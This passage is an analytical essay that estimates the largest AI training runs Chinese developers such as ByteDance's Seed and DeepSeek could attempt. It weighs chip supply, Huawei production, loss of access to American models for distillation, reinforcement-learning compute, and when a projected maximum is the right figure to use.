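On this view, a forecaster should expect a run near the limit even though no single company is likely to attempt one.

But Chinese developers' decisions are not independent, because they buy from the same limited supply of chips, raise money from many of the same investors and react to the same American rules. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their interest in other kinds of progress to industry-wide constraints and Beijing's priorities, which affect them all.

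Suppose conditions are good half the time, when each of the five companies has a 50% chance of a very large run, and bad the other half, when each has a 10% chance. Each company's average chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one such run falls to 69%. If all five always made the same choice, that chance would be 30%.

There is a bigger problem with the 83%. A developer near its own limit doesn't necessarily train the country's largest model. If the practical limit is half of the 90-day ceiling, with the other half kept for customers and research, the limits are very different:

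| Developer | Run at the practical limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 × 10^26 |
| Average of the top five without Seed | 4 × 10^26 |
| Seed | 2 × 10^27 |

DeepSeek could make an extraordinary effort and still train a smaller model than Seed would with its usual division of compute. An average company in the second row would roughly match Seed's ordinary run. Only Seed could get near 2 × 10^27, so on these assumptions the chance of a run that large is 30%.

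The "expected" largest run can mean either the most likely size or the average across possible outcomes. If Seed has a 30% chance of a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP and otherwise does one of 4 × 10^26, the most likely size is 4 × 10^26, but the average is almost 9 × 10^26. The average is the right figure for adding up costs or risks across possible futures. The 30% is only an illustration, and ByteDance's reported plans suggest that it is too high, since even their most ambitious version is about a quarter of the practical limit. At 10%, the average falls to about 5.6 × 10^26.

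### If Chinese developers get more chips

More chips raise the first number in the calculation, but the effect on the largest run depends on who gets them. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong and Seed got a quarter of them, Seed's stock would rise by about 17%, while the same share would nearly triple DeepSeek's. Most of the benefit of a large delivery could therefore go to companies that don't train the largest model.

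The kind of chip matters too, because chips of the H200's generation could go straight into training. The Institute for Progress estimates that with them, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that looser limits on chip sales could allow China to build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

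Huawei's chips would help less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, but half of them are Ascend 950PRs, which have slower memory and are best suited to processing users' prompts. The 950PRs would enlarge a training run only by freeing Nvidia chips from that work. Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

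A developer's largest run probably also grows more slowly than its stock of chips. DeepSeek seems to have had about 4,000 B300-equivalents when it trained V4-Pro, and Anthropic had about 400,000, a hundred times as many, at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's runs of 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP were only 10 to 30 times as large as V4-Pro's. If that pattern held generally, doubling a company's chips would make its largest run 40 to 70% larger. Two companies are a very small sample, and they also differ in their methods and customers.

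The leading developer's share of national compute can also change. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry, and OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Holding Seed's share at 25% until 2030 would underestimate it if compute becomes similarly concentrated in China, and could overestimate it if Washington cuts off Seed's rented chips.

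The optimistic projection for Huawei shows how much these choices matter. Under it, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or about 6 million B300-equivalents. If one developer got a quarter of them, the steps used for Seed would give 1.7 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Applying the slower growth to Seed's 4 × 10^26 FLOP gives about 10^27 instead. Under the less optimistic projection for 2028, a quarter of Huawei's annual output would be only 100,000 B300-equivalents, less than a third of what Seed has now.

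### If access to frontier models closes

Developers that distil American models would need about three times as much training compute to keep the same lag if they could not use those models. In that case, the projected maximum seems to need a smaller correction, because these developers would have more reason to do large runs.

They would also have fewer chips for those runs. A follower with less to copy would have to test more ideas itself, so the share of its research compute that goes to final runs could fall from MiniMax's 23% towards OpenAI's 10%. It would also have to generate more of its own training data, a task that Dean expects to take about a fifth of a leading company's compute.

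If DeepSeek had a tenth of Seed's chips and divided them the same way, it would do a run of 4 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the share going to its final run fell from 23% to 10%, the top of that range would fall by more than half, just when DeepSeek wanted to triple the run. It could take chips away from serving customers, who can already get its models from other hosts, or it could accept a longer lag. The loss of access therefore makes the forecast more uncertain without clearly raising it.

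Seed says it doesn't distil, so its training data would change least. It would still lose what it learns by watching the leaders. For instance, if American companies kept their best models private, Seed would have to pay for its own experiments to find out which new abilities were possible.

### If reinforcement learning takes more compute

Dean expects post-training to take at least 90% of the leading company's training compute in 2027, with no large pretraining runs. ByteDance's plans suggest that this won't happen so soon in China, but a shift toward post-training is plausible.

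Reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per hour of chip time than pretraining. Suppose Seed used nine-tenths of the chip time in its largest final run for reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation instead of 30%. With the same number of chips, the total would fall from between 4 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP to between 1.6 and 3.7 × 10^26, and pretraining alone would be only 4 to 9 × 10^25. Denain and Wu's appendix assumes a utilisation of 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning, so the fall could be larger.

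Seed might use more chip time, since it could run this work at separate sites and perhaps on serving chips that are idle at night. Doubling the chip time would bring the total back to between 3.2 and 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters should therefore specify whether their estimates for 2027 and later cover only pretraining or all of training, because all of training could use several times as much compute.

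### When to use the maximum

The projected maximum is the right figure for questions about what a developer could do if it had to. A government estimating how much warning it would have of a very large Chinese run should use it, because ByteDance could stop its experiments and turn customers away in an emergency. With every chip, Seed could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 22 days. An inspector checking compliance with an international limit on training runs would have the same reason to count chips and ignore how companies normally use them.

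A maximum is also useful for testing whether a conclusion holds under generous assumptions. The AI Futures Project did this with a scenario in which China pools its compute, and found that the leading American company would still have more. That finding is stronger if China pools less. The scenario's assumptions are generous to China, so they would make a poor forecast of what it will do.

Seed's central ceiling of 4 × 10^27 FLOP assumes a 90-day run on the most likely number of chips, so it is not a worst case. With the chip count at the top of Pilz and Khan's interval and 180 days of training, the ceiling would be 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. An estimate that allows for a national project would also include other companies' chips.

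The limit is much lower for training on chips that Washington can't switch off. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and will have 141,000 in early 2028. At 30% utilisation, the whole campus could perform 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days now and 6.5 × 10^26 in 2028. A larger run on Huawei's chips would need a bigger site, a longer schedule or a way to train across several campuses.

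A projected maximum for Chinese models gives a misleading estimate of how far they will trail American ones unless it is compared with a projected maximum for American models. Comparing Seed's maximum with the 10^26 FLOP that most Claude models stayed below would put ByteDance 40-fold ahead, but comparing it with the maximum for an average top-five American developer puts ByteDance behind, with about a quarter of the compute.
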